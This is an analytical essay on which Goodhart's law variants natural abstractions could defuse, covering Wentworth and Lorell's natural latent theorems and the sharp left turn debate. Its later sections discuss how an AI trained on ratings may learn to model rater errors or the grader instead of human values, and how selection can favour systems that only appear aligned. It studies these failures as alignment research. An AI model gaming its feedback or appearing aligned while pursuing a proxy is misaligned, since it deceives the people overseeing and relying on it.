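# Which variants of Goodhart's law natural abstractions can and cannot defuse

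## Goodhart's law, its four variants, and the idea of a natural abstraction

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone uses the measure to pursue that goal. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, noticed this in monetary policy. Central banks were using money supply targets to guide policy, relying on past relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, but those relationships kept breaking down. Goodhart was not surprised that they weakened somewhat, given the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74. But in a passage reposted under the title *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalled being struck that the breakdowns seemed worst in the measures the authorities had chosen as targets.

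At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this as a law, saying that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke. Most people today know a blunter version, which is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Every case involves a target, V, which is what people actually want more of, and a proxy, U, which someone optimises instead, usually because V is hard to observe or compute. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models this with a set of possible states of the world and two functions, one giving each state its true value and the other its score on the metric. A decision-maker who cannot work with V directly picks a threshold c and admits only the states where U is at least c. Selection pressure is how strongly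 the process favours states with a high proxy score. Raising c increases it. Another way to apply selection pressure is to draw n states at random and keep the one that scores highest, in which case the pressure grows with n. Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" to mean a collapse of the statistical relationship between U and V caused by the optimisation. How much this matters depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy, which is why they think it is especially critical for artificial intelligence.

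### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The paper builds on a taxonomy Scott Garrabrant posted in December 2017, in which he argued that people were using the name "Goodhart's law" for at least four different mechanisms. Basketball can illustrate all of them, with V as skill at the game and U as height.

*Regressional Goodhart.* Tall people are better at basketball on average, but suppose the best player alive is 6'3" (1.91 m). A random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good, and someone who picks purely by height will pass over the best player. In the simplest model, U = V + X, where U is the proxy, V is the goal and X is noise. A state with a very high U probably has both a high V and a high X, so V is predictably lower than U. Choosing the tallest candidate still beats choosing at random, but the chooser gets less skill than they would expect if height measured it exactly.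 Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any metric that is not exact.

*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer applies. This happens either because the learned rule was a simplification that worked well enough in the ordinary range, or because the world behaves differently past some point. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8'11" (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet, so the usual relationship between height and skill did not extend to him. If height and skill followed a joint normal distribution even at the extremes, the regressional shortfall would remain but the extremal failure would never occur.

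*Causal Goodhart* occurs when someone intervenes to raise the proxy U in a way that does not raise the goal V, even though the two are correlated. A coach who notices that tall teams win could give his players high-heeled shoes, which would make them taller but also slow them down and hurt their feet. Someone who takes up basketball to grow taller makes the same mistake in reverse. A scout who only selects tall people avoids the problem, because causal Goodhart requires an intervention.

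In *adversarial Goodhart*, another agent with its own goals knows what the proxy is and arranges for high scores to coincide with what that agent wants. For example, aspiring players who learn that scouts pick by height lie about their height. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where such an agent acts on its own account from "cobra effects", where the decision-maker's own incentive creates the behaviour. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story that the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

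These mechanisms often occur together, and an adversary can work through any of the other three. It is debatable whether all four belong under one heading. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed, and *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all. Suppose height and skill correlate imperfectly, but a seven-footer is still better on average than someone of 6'3". Then height was a decent but imperfect measure before anyone selected on it, and it still is at the top of the range. The piece would reserve the name for failures beyond the "irreducible error" of any imperfect measure, though it grants that people underestimate how far two well-correlated quantities can diverge at the extremes.

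The same author finds "adversarial" too broad. It would have to cover executives who inflate their earnings reports to collect a bonus, and perhaps also a software agent that interferes with the reporting of its own reward, and it isn't obvious that these belong in one category. The author also worried that regressional and extremal Goodhart have statistical definitions while the definition of adversarial Goodhart refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories are exclusive or complete, but is now mostly untroubled by this. Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had already described the adversarial category as the least clear of the four, and that he had since come to see every multi-agent failure as a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination.

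An imperfect measure causes losses whether or not they count as instances of Goodhart's law, so the dispute over the name matters little when asking what a better concept could fix. A rival typology from the research group Convergence Analysis raises a more important disagreement. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* traces every Goodhart problem to a mistaken belief about the causal relationships between what an agent does, what it wants and what it measures. The agent may be wrong about which variables influence which (structure), the form of that influence (function), or the distribution of the random components (randomness). On this account, an agent with all the relevant facts and enough computing power to use them would in principle make no Goodhart errors.

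If that is right, Goodhart's law results from ignorance and should fade as minds improve. Manheim and Garrabrant do not quite agree. On their account, causal Goodhart can arise without any uncertainty or misunderstanding, simply because the decision-maker's action changes the relationship between proxy and target. Mateusz would probably answer that the agent had then failed to model its own effects. The typology also assumes that the agent has the right preferences over the target, which more causal knowledge would not obviously supply. For an AI that has to learn what people value, the proxy may be the AI's own concept of value. If that concept is wrong, a flawless causal model would help the AI achieve the wrong thing more reliably.

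### What makes an abstraction natural

So it matters a good deal whether an AI's concepts would resemble human ones. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has argued that they probably would. His usual example, in *Alignment By Default*, is a tree. A physical model that tracked every atom in a forest would contain all the information about its trees, although nothing in it would be labeled "tree". No real system can pass that much information around, so anything that has to predict the forest with limited resources needs a shorter description. Grouping certain atoms together as a tree is a very good one, because it makes it possible to predict roughly where the roots and the shade will be, and what will still be standing next year. A person and a machine could both arrive at this concept independently.

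Wentworth called the general claim the natural abstraction hypothesis, and in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) he divided it into three parts:

- *Abstractability*: for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- *Human-compatibility*: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
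- *Convergence*: a wide variety of minds, natural and artificial, learn and use approximately the same summaries.

The clearest examples of abstractability come from physics. Balls bouncing in a closed box have an enormous number of positions and velocities, but chaos scrambles almost all of that information, leaving only the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. A gear consists of countless jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all one needs to predict the gearbox's behavior. A dozen or so variables determine the speed of a sled on a slope, out of billions that could conceivably have mattered.

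It is harder to show that the things people care about are natural abstractions than to show that gears are. Wentworth treats abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims and convergence as partly provable by theorems, and in 2021 he thought that even the tools for testing these claims were missing. His later formal version of a natural abstraction, the natural latent, belongs to the definition of an exact match. Evidence from existing AI systems is also hard to interpret. Networks trained on human photographs, text and code may learn human concepts because of their training data, which would be a weaker finding than convergence among minds in general.

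People care about things like trees, cars and other people, and not directly about arrangements of particles, so if the hypothesis holds, the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. Whether "what humans value" is itself a natural abstraction is a separate question. Many readers' first instinct is to say no, because human values look like a heap of accidental heuristics that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies in *Alignment By Default* that trees are a complicated pile of accidents too, and any good predictor can still notice a thing with a messy origin. That seems right, but it only removes an objection and doesn't show that human values are a natural abstraction.

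In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, which compares his views with those of the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he also considers what would follow if the hypothesis failed badly. He supposes that human concepts cannot be faithfully translated into an AI's internal language, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit inside the system. Full alignment with human values would then be impossible.

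### Where the two ideas meet

Goodhart's law and natural abstractions both bear on a dispute about what happens to an AI's values as its abilities grow. The best-known statement of the pessimistic view is *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares thinks an AI will at some point become good at operating far outside its training conditions, but will not keep its good behaviour there. He called this the "sharp left turn".

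He reasons that competence has something like an attractor well. Systems can learn the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully in many different training environments, because the same logic underlies all of them. The one thing the well leaves free is what the system optimises for, and nothing comparable pulls that towards what people want. Yudkowsky makes the same point, noting that experience corrects false beliefs but not a goal that fits every test case and goes wrong elsewhere.

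Soares's main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors only for reproductive fitness, and it did so by giving them a taste for food and sex, which was a good proxy for fitness in the ancestral environment. When humans became clever enough to reshape their surroundings, they still didn't eat or mate out of concern for fitness, and they invented condoms. New abilities bring new reachable states and more selection pressure at once, which is about the worst combination for a proxy that was only good enough for the old conditions.

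Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution is a poor model of AI training. Animals perform billions of learning steps in a lifetime, but nearly all of what they learn is lost when they die, so the human leap in capability may reflect a peculiarity of evolution. This objection weakens the prediction of a *sudden* jump, but it does less to address the worry that a goal that fits the training cases might not fit new ones, even if those arrive gradually.

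The reply that matters most here concerns what sort of thing evolution installed. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, reviewed the whole debate in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (January 2025) and imagined a designer who gives early humans drives such as a liking for whatever sets off the sweetness detectors on the tongue. A drive like that attaches to a sensation, and ice cream satisfies it perfectly. Nobody in the ancestral environment had the concept of reproductive fitness, so there was no way to make anyone want it as such. AI developers might do better, by tying an AI's motivation to a concept that it has already learned. A reader responding to Byrnes put the general principle well: conceptual representations carry over to new situations further than sensory ones do, since that is what they are for, and behaviour that rests on concepts should therefore carry over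 as well. Add the premise that the relevant concepts are natural, and Soares's missing attractor well seems to reappear, at least for *having* the right concept. (Getting an AI to pursue it is a different problem.)

Byrnes leans pessimistic, though he doesn't think the idea is certain to fail. An AI that keeps discovering things for itself will repeatedly have to overhaul its picture of the world, and it will find options nobody had considered when its goals were set. He knows of no historical precedent for a learned concept remaining stable as a goal through such changes.

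If an AI held the human concept of what is valuable and chose its actions by it, some of the four Goodhart mechanisms might vanish, some might only shrink, and some might persist because selection favours states where the AI's concept and the human target differ. Which outcome each mechanism has largely depends on what it means for the two to match. Under Wentworth's convergence claim, the AI and humans would have approximately the same concepts, which could mean either of two things. A typical-case match means that the concepts agree on average, or with high probability, over states as they ordinarily occur. A match on all reachable states is more demanding, because the concepts must agree on every state the AI could bring about, however rare it was before. A basketball scout whose idea of a good player is right about nearly everyone he will ever meet has a typical-case match, but he could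 still misjudge someone as extreme as Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record.

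## What it would mean for two minds' concepts to match exactly

Two people can predict the same events equally well and still think about them in quite different terms, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued about scientific theories. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that an AI will share human concepts, because the AI could predict everything a person can without using any of those concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions under which one mind's concept must exist in some form inside the other.

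The setting has two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who assign probabilities to what they might observe and revise them by the rules of probability. They watch the same environment, and their observations have at least two parts, X₁ and X₂, which might be two regions of space or two moments in time. Each agent explains the observations using *latent variables*, which are quantities that nobody observes directly, as when a doctor explains a fever and a rash by an infection. In this framework, a concept is a latent variable.

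Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the observations into parts, and they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂. Their latents may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell only require that each agent's latent account for everything the parts have to do with each other. This condition is *mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent Λ, the parts are independent, so that

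P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The standard example is rolling a die with an unknown bias. Early rolls help predict later ones only because they carry information about the bias. Someone who already knew the bias would learn nothing more about later rolls from the early ones.

The other condition, *redundancy*, is that each part alone is enough to work out the latent. In a photograph of a bike, almost any small patch of the frame shows the bike's colour. Formally, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ r for every part i. The conditional entropy H is the average number of bits that someone who knows Xᵢ would still need in order to specify Λ, and r is zero in the exact case.

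A natural latent satisfies both conditions. In a gas at equilibrium, each of two well-separated chunks gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and the estimates agree, so the temperature is redundant. Chaos scrambles nearly all the other information one chunk could provide about the other, so the molecular details of the two chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent over the chunks.

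### Why the concept has to be there

The paper's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and that another variable, Λ′, is redundant. Alice can then compute Λ′ from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and the two results always agree. But given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two results are too. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so anyone who knows Λ also knows Λ′. If mediation holds only to within an error of m bits, and redundancy to within r bits for each of the two parts, then Λ leaves at most m + 2r bits of uncertainty about Λ′.

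Alice can be a person and Bob an AI. The AI's concept is a mediator by assumption. If the person's concept is a natural latent, it is redundant, so it is a function of the AI's concept. The AI's concept need not be natural and may contain much more, but it must contain the person's concept. If both concepts are natural, each determines the other, so they carry the same information under different labels.

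Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, or he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The paper's worked example shows how large the errors can be. Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two medians will nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. For someone who knows only the second batch of flips, the remaining uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits on average. A rough calculation gives about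 the same answer. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03 either way, and the coin has about a 6% chance of being that close to fair. In that range the median is nearly a toss-up, so the uncertainty is about one bit.

Mediation holds exactly here, because the flips are independent given the bias. By the theorem, then, the bias leaves at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of the median unknown. (Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that more careful bookkeeping brings this down to 0.058.)

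### How much disagreement a small error allows

Wentworth and Lorell give only the figure in bits. They don't derive a rate of disagreement from it, but doing so takes only a standard inequality.

Suppose Alice's concept is the answer to a yes/no question, such as whether people would welcome a given outcome, and Bob's concept leaves 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that answer. A translator who knows Bob's concept will guess the more likely answer each time. If the less likely answer has probability p, the guess is wrong with probability p, and the entropy of the answer is at least 2p bits. Averaged over all cases, the error rate is therefore at most half the conditional entropy, or 6%. It reaches 6% if Bob's concept gives no information about the answer in 12% of cases and determines it in the rest, because the translator then guesses wrong in half of that 12%. If the uncertainty is the same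 in every case, the error rate is about 1.6%.

These figures limit the size of the disagreement set, the states that the two concepts classify differently even after the best possible translation. They don't show that any such states exist, or where to look for them. In the example of Carol's coin, a few formulas describe the whole problem, so it is easy to see that the uncertain cases are the nearly fair coins. These cases are also harmless, since it hardly matters how one classifies a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time. But the bound doesn't depend on the stakes, so a bit of uncertainty about a catastrophe counts exactly as much as a bit of uncertainty about a borderline case.

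All the errors are also averages under the reference distribution, the distribution of states as they ordinarily occur. The mediation error is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between a state's true probability and the probability it would have if the parts were exactly independent given the latent. Conditional entropy is an average over the same distribution. A state that almost never occurs therefore adds almost nothing to either. If the disagreement set has a total probability of one in a billion, the same kind of calculation shows that it can add at most about 31 billionths of a bit. Nobody could measure an error that small in a real system, so no measured bound could rule out such a set.

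This is harmless for someone who encounters states as often as they ordinarily occur. Extremal Goodhart concerns whether it stays harmless when an optimiser picks states by their score.

### Agreement with probability 1

If the error is exactly zero, the translator is right with probability 1, so the two concepts agree on every state with positive probability, however small. This is a much better guarantee, but it still does not cover states that Alice and Bob both consider impossible.

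An exact natural latent can be useful only if some combinations of X₁ and X₂ never occur. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some quantity computed from X₁ always equals some quantity computed from X₂, and the parts are otherwise independent. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ could occur, the two quantities would have to be equal in all of them. This is possible only if both quantities are constant, and a concept that never varies is useless.

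Suppose Alice measures the temperature of a gas in the left half of a box and Bob measures it in the right half. While the gas is in equilibrium, one half is never hot when the other is cold, so they agree. If someone then puts a heater at one end, the two readings differ, and the earlier agreement doesn't settle which of them is "the temperature", or whether the box still has one. An AI that acts on the world is like the person with the heater. The theorems assume a single shared distribution, but the AI's actions replace it with another, about which Alice and Bob may never have agreed.

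Two concepts match in typical cases if the set of states where they disagree is improbable under the reference distribution. They match on all reachable states if the AI could not bring about any state where they disagree. The natural latent theorems guarantee the typical-case match, but they guarantee the stronger one only if the error is exactly zero and every state the AI could reach already had positive probability under the reference distribution.

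Some concepts might still qualify. If the regularity that makes a concept natural is a law of physics, such as the conservation of energy, no action can produce a state that violates it. Most everyday concepts lack this protection. A gear's rotation rate can be measured from any patch of the gear, but only while the gear is in one piece, and anything that can act on the gear can break it. Concepts about human welfare seem much more like the gear's rotation rate than like energy.

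### Agents who only nearly agree

Wentworth and Lorell allow for errors in mediation and redundancy, but they assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly about the observations. This matters because they had already found that near-agreement is not enough. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, while the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about one in 2⁵⁰, so 50 bits of evidence could change either agent's mind.

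The agents' natural latents are about as different as they could be, even though a 50-bit difference looks small on a million-bit system. For the agent who trusts the channel, the natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while for the other it is empty because there is nothing to explain. Both latents satisfy the two conditions almost perfectly.

Several readers thought this was not a flaw. The agents in the example expect to see very different things, and a person and an AI that have learned from broadly similar data presumably do not differ in this way. One reader compared the example to a field with two rival theories, where a single clever experiment can change how researchers divide up their subject. This defence seems fair, but if a modest amount of evidence can justify replacing one set of concepts with another, an AI that keeps learning may not keep the concepts it started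 with. That is close to Steven Byrnes's worry about learned concepts as goals.

Wentworth and Lorell found a different construction that partly fixes this. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but the agents' inferences about the channel from any given value differ by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound of this kind, which they call mediocre. It gets worse as the number of variables grows.

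*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* presents a theorem about mixtures of several distributions. If a latent is natural over the mixture and stays natural as the proportions change, then it is approximately natural over each component distribution. The motivating question was what makes the redness of a marker and the redness of a car the same thing. A concept of value that passed this test would carry over from ordinary conditions to ones an AI had created, provided that someone had anticipated those conditions and included them in the mixture.

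Some of the mathematics is unsettled. Rolling a die 500 times reveals only the first few decimal places of its bias, so the rolls estimate the latent but do not determine it exactly. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes his attempts with Jeremy Gillen to prove that whenever a stochastic latent like this exists, a deterministic one that is almost as good also exists. Harwood and Gillen had earlier found a mistake in Wentworth and Lorell's proof of a related result. Lorell repaired the proof in October 2025 by measuring errors differently, but said he was not sure which measure was right.

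None of these results covers the effects of actions. One reader of the tiny-mixtures example suggested that a good measure of distance between two world models should take interventions into account. Cifuentes (2026) studies models that include interventions in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*. A transducer is a machine with hidden states that receives an action and produces an observation at each step. A simple one has two states, produces 0, 1, 0, 1 while the action is "continue", and pauses when it is "stay". A machine with four states can behave identically, and merging its states in pairs turns it into the simple one. Cifuentes asks whether machines that behave almost identically can still be approximately mapped onto a common minimal machine.

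Two implementations of the same behaviour do not always have even an approximate map between them, even when the behaviour is simple. Such maps do exist for some linear transducers, whose states are vectors and which allow negative "probabilities". If a behaviour has a finite-dimensional linear model, then the minimal linear model of any sufficiently similar behaviour maps onto it, with an error at most proportional to the difference between the behaviours. A similar result holds, under mild extra conditions, for predictive transducers, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state.

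This comes closer to what a match on all reachable states would need, because a transducer's behaviour includes what would happen after every sequence of actions, including untried ones. But it also starts from a stronger assumption, and two agents who have only watched ordinary sequences of actions have little reason to agree about the rest. It is also uncertain whether real networks contain transducers. Cifuentes cites experiments that found signs of predictive structure, but knows of none that found linear transducers in the hidden layers of modern models.

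### Objections to the formalism

Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), two years before the paper with Lorell, and some of what they criticised has since improved. The main theorem at the time, the telephone theorem, described what information survives in the limit as it passes along an endless chain of variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the abstractions people use apply at middle distances. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but in another galaxy noise has erased the information about it.

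Nate Soares had a similar complaint about a related theorem. It needed infinitely many variables, but the world has only finitely many windows, so he could not see what the theorem had to do with the concept of a window. Wentworth accepted the criticism and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. The 2025 theorems largely answer this criticism, since they apply to as few as two variables and give explicit error bounds. These bounds loosen as the number of parts grows, which is why Wentworth and Lorell prefer to treat 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

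A harder objection is that redundancy depends on how a system is divided into parts. Chan, Lang and Jenner describe two particles that are always either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. The sign is redundant because it can be read from either particle's position. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and the redundancy disappears in that description. Wentworth answers that physical influence is local, which gives minds a strong reason to divide the world into neighbouring patches rather than strange combinations of distant ones. Jenner was tentatively unconvinced, since the centre of mass of a large group of particles seems reasonable to talk about. The 2025 paper does not resolve this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on some division, and its guarantee holds only relative to that division.

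The objection that matters most for using an AI's concepts is that information theory ignores how a mind encodes its information. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If such a function gives a different output for every input, the output contains all the information in the input. The conditional entropy of the input given the output is then zero, yet nobody can recover the input in a reasonable time. An AI's latent might likewise determine the human concept without giving us a practical way to compute it. When people hope that an AI will share their concepts, they mean that translation will be fairly easy, but the theorems guarantee only that it is possible in principle. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that this problem had become his main focus.

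*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) gives a rival definition with the same weakness. It counts two concepts as equivalent when a short program can recover each from the other. The definition applies to one particular record of experience, so it does not involve averages over a distribution. But it sets no limit on how long the program may run, and a short program can reverse a cryptographic function if it can try every possible input.

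Hu's account is more helpful on what happens at the edges of a concept. Human concepts change as people learn: astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet, and the morning star and the evening star turned out to be one object. In Hu's theory, each new piece of experience goes to whichever concept can describe it most briefly. On this view, a match between two minds' concepts covers what they have experienced so far. It extends to new cases only if both minds redraw their concepts' boundaries in the same way, which may take further communication.

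The theorems only show what follows if a concept is a natural latent, and Wentworth and Lorell note that for many distributions no natural latent exists. The theorems also don't prove that minds will use the natural latents that do exist. For that, Wentworth and Lorell offer an intuitive argument that a system with limited bandwidth will tend to use natural latents, because these are the smallest variables that still explain how the parts relate. Chan, Lang and Jenner had pointed out in 2023 that no theorem proved this, and that none showed natural abstractions to be distinct from one another. For example, nothing in the mathematics they reviewed ruled out a mind that tracked some arbitrary mixture of a gear's rotation rate and its temperature. They thought, though, that it might be better to look for empirical evidence than for proofs. They also objected that Wentworth had called it "basically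 proven" that the relevant summaries are small, when no theorem addressed their size, and he conceded that he had been overexcited.

There is some informal evidence of convergence. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, they must have almost entirely worked out its possible meanings before they heard it. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, and Chan, Lang and Jenner regard similarity among humans as weak evidence about minds in general. Soares suspects that a definition of natural abstractions loose enough to include windows will include a vast number of others, and that the ones a mind attends to will depend heavily on its architecture, training and objectives. The programme has few people to settle such questions, an estimated equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers according to the entry *Natural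 abstractions* in a directory of AI safety research.

To apply the theorems to human values, we would also have to specify the parts, which are less obvious than they are for a gas. X₁ might be what people say they want and X₂ what they choose when they have the chance, but these often conflict. When they do, it is harder to recover a single answer from either one alone, which raises the redundancy error and loosens the bound on disagreement.

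## The difference between having the concept of human values and pursuing it

An AI could have the human concept of value without acting on it, just as a con artist can understand what his victims care about and use this against them. The hope that natural abstractions could defuse Goodhart's law therefore depends on two premises, that the AI's concept of value matches the human one and that the AI chooses its actions by that concept. The natural latent theorems address only the first premise. If the second is false, the proxy U is whatever the AI chooses its actions by instead, such as a prediction of how people will rate its answers. All four Goodhart mechanisms could then make that proxy diverge from the target, however good the unused concept was.

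### Whether values are natural in the way that trees are

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth compared values to the branching pattern of a tree. The pattern is a property of the tree, so a good summary of trees will include something about how they branch. He expected humans to "have values" in roughly the same way. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would end up with a simple embedding of human values, meaning that some easily specified part of the system, such as a direction in a network's activations, would represent them.

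Wentworth later said that the essay did a poor job of separating this claim from the one about the *inputs* to human values. He raised his confidence that the inputs are natural abstractions to at least 85%, but is agnostic about the values themselves, mainly because values can differ widely between cultures, even though people who share a culture can infer each other's fairly easily. He thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely to be natural abstractions, though he agrees with Nate Soares that the human versions may be natural only in an environment made up mainly of human minds.

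The later 85% figure can't replace the 70%, because the essay's argument requires an embedding of values, and the 85% is about the inputs to values. Two minds could agree completely about what freedom and safety are and still disagree about whether a curfew is worth it. An AI with only the inputs would have to learn from another source how people weigh them, and any mistake in the weights would create a disagreement set.

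A reader of Wentworth's pointed out that "human values are a natural abstraction" can mean either that most civilisations would come up with the concept on their own, or only that minds dealing with humans regularly would form it. Most civilisations would probably come up with the concept of a sphere, but hardly any would think of the exact shape of a human body without meeting humans. The reader thought human values were like the body, and that this was probably good enough for an AI surrounded by people. But human minds are messy, and there may be several valid ways to describe what one person values, and several more to combine the values of many people. The AI might find a short list of candidates instead of a single concept.

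### Concepts that depend on the mind that holds them

Yudkowsky gave a more specific reason for doubt in a 2024 comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the environment that every mind has to predict. He expects AIs and humans to share fewer concepts about what one can do with things, and far fewer of what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. His example is "easy to understand". An AI that has nothing like effort may lack this category, since easiness isn't part of the environment, and might instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method work on them. Yudkowsky considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective.

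Much of what people want concerns their own experiences, such as being happy or free of pain, and they also want some control over their own futures. A participant in the discussion contrasted this with a robot that minimises the amount of blue in the universe. That goal involves the robot itself only if the robot is blue.

Another reader replied that human *behaviour* also depends on what goes on inside people, so anything that predicts people well has to model that too. Treating people as if they pursue goals is an efficient way to predict them, so the AI should end up representing human values as fairly explicit variables. These would include values that people profess but don't live by, since those affect what people say. The reader saw little reason to expect the AI's own values to be related to the human values it models.

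Wentworth replied to Yudkowsky about a year and a half later, along similar lines. He thought it obvious that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" in its own thinking the way a person does. But many kinds of minds might form the concept "easy for a *human* to understand" in order to predict humans. People could still use that concept, as long as they didn't expect the AI to care about it. Similarly, an ornithologist may learn to predict perfectly which plumage peahens find attractive without being attracted to it herself.

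On what seems to me the natural reading of the exchange, Wentworth can defend the first premise for reflective concepts only by allowing that the second doesn't follow from it.

 

Wentworth had also changed his mind about corrigibility. To describe it, Yudkowsky imagines an error-prone AI building another AI, and asks how the first would want the second to behave. That description is very reflective, but Wentworth pointed out that there might be a simpler way to describe the same behaviour. He thinks it overlaps with how agents treat instrumental goals, which they pursue only as a means to something else. The first jobs he would give a powerful AI are also closer to hard science and engineering, and shouldn't require many reflective concepts. That plan may be sensible, but it avoids relying on the AI's concept of value, so it doesn't show that the concept would be right.

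Yudkowsky guessed that more of their disagreement was about whether machine learning could robustly point an AI in any direction its builders chose, even if the AI had a concept that matched their intention. He doubted that it could, and Wentworth replied that he didn't expect it to either. So the two disagree about the first premise but largely agree that ordinary training won't secure the second.

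### Using a model of values to predict feedback

*Alignment By Default* describes how training might still lead a network to pursue human values. Developers first train the network on prediction, and it learns a simple embedding of human values. They then train it further on feedback about what people want. Wentworth stresses that any such data is at best a proxy. A rating records what a rater said, and raters get tired, miss errors and like flattery. Ordinarily, a learner would pick up the rating process, including its mistakes, and Goodhart's law would apply to the result.

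But if the data is so noisy that the raters' systematic mistakes don't show, the ratings fit human values about as well as they fit the process that produced them. Since the network already has a model of human values, the easiest way to score well is to use that model as a proxy for the ratings, which are themselves the developers' proxy for human values.

For this to work, the data has to be good enough to single out human values from everything else the network could use, but too poor to reveal how the ratings were produced. Wentworth calls this a window and says it may not exist. He expects most training objectives to miss it, because they are so far from human values that even a little data reveals the difference. Developers might still reach it by trying many objectives and keeping the AIs that seem to behave well, but this selects for *seeming* to behave well. The main failure he expects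 is deception in a broad sense, in which the process produces a system that appears to work, whether or not anything in it intends to deceive.

He gave this step a 10–20% chance, assuming the embedding exists. Multiplying by his 70% for the embedding gives 7–14%, consistent with his overall short-term estimate of about 10%. He put the long-term chance at maybe half that, because the first aligned AI would have to help align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to tell whether it was aligned. If it was, he considered the situation close to the best case, since an AI that pursued a basically correct model of human values wouldn't pass growing errors on to the systems it designed.

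He held these views in 2020. In 2024 he gave a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right that AI concepts will be alien to ours, which suggests he had become more confident about shared concepts in general. His remark that he doesn't expect training to aim an AI robustly doesn't suggest he had become more hopeful about the second step.

### Why a capable learner may leave the window

Random noise in ratings is weak protection against a learner modelling the raters instead of true value. Suppose that raters misjudge each answer by half a point, too high for some kinds of answer and too low for others, and that each rating also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. A learner that models the raters captures the half-point errors that a learner predicting ratings from true value misses. If the noise is normally distributed, each rating favours the model of the raters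 by b²/(2σ²) nats on average, where b is the size of the systematic error and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In this example, that is about 0.03 nats, or 0.045 bits.

Now suppose the network needs 1,000 more bits to specify the raters' habits than to use its existing concept of value. The model of the raters would overtake the concept of value after about 22,000 ratings. These numbers are made up, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Using the simpler, natural concept saves a fixed number of bits, while the saving from modelling the raters grows with every rating. Doubling the noise would quadruple the number of ratings needed, but the model of the raters would still overtake the concept of value. A learner that keeps getting data will stay with human values only if the raters make no systematic mistakes that it can represent.

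Human values may not have much of a head start over human approval. Raters are people, and a network that predicts people well enough to represent what they value can probably also represent what they approve of when asked. If human values are a natural abstraction, human approval seems about equally likely to be one, and it fits the ratings better.

Wentworth, playing devil's advocate in the 2024 discussion, described an extreme case: an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. To pass an exam, it wouldn't need to think about what the questions mean. It could predict which marks on the paper would lead the physical system known as the grader to award points. Exam coaches already tell students to guess what the graders will accept. Any training signal is in the end some physical event, so a learner that can predict the event directly has no need for the concept that the event was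 supposed to measure. (He said that this was not his median expectation.)

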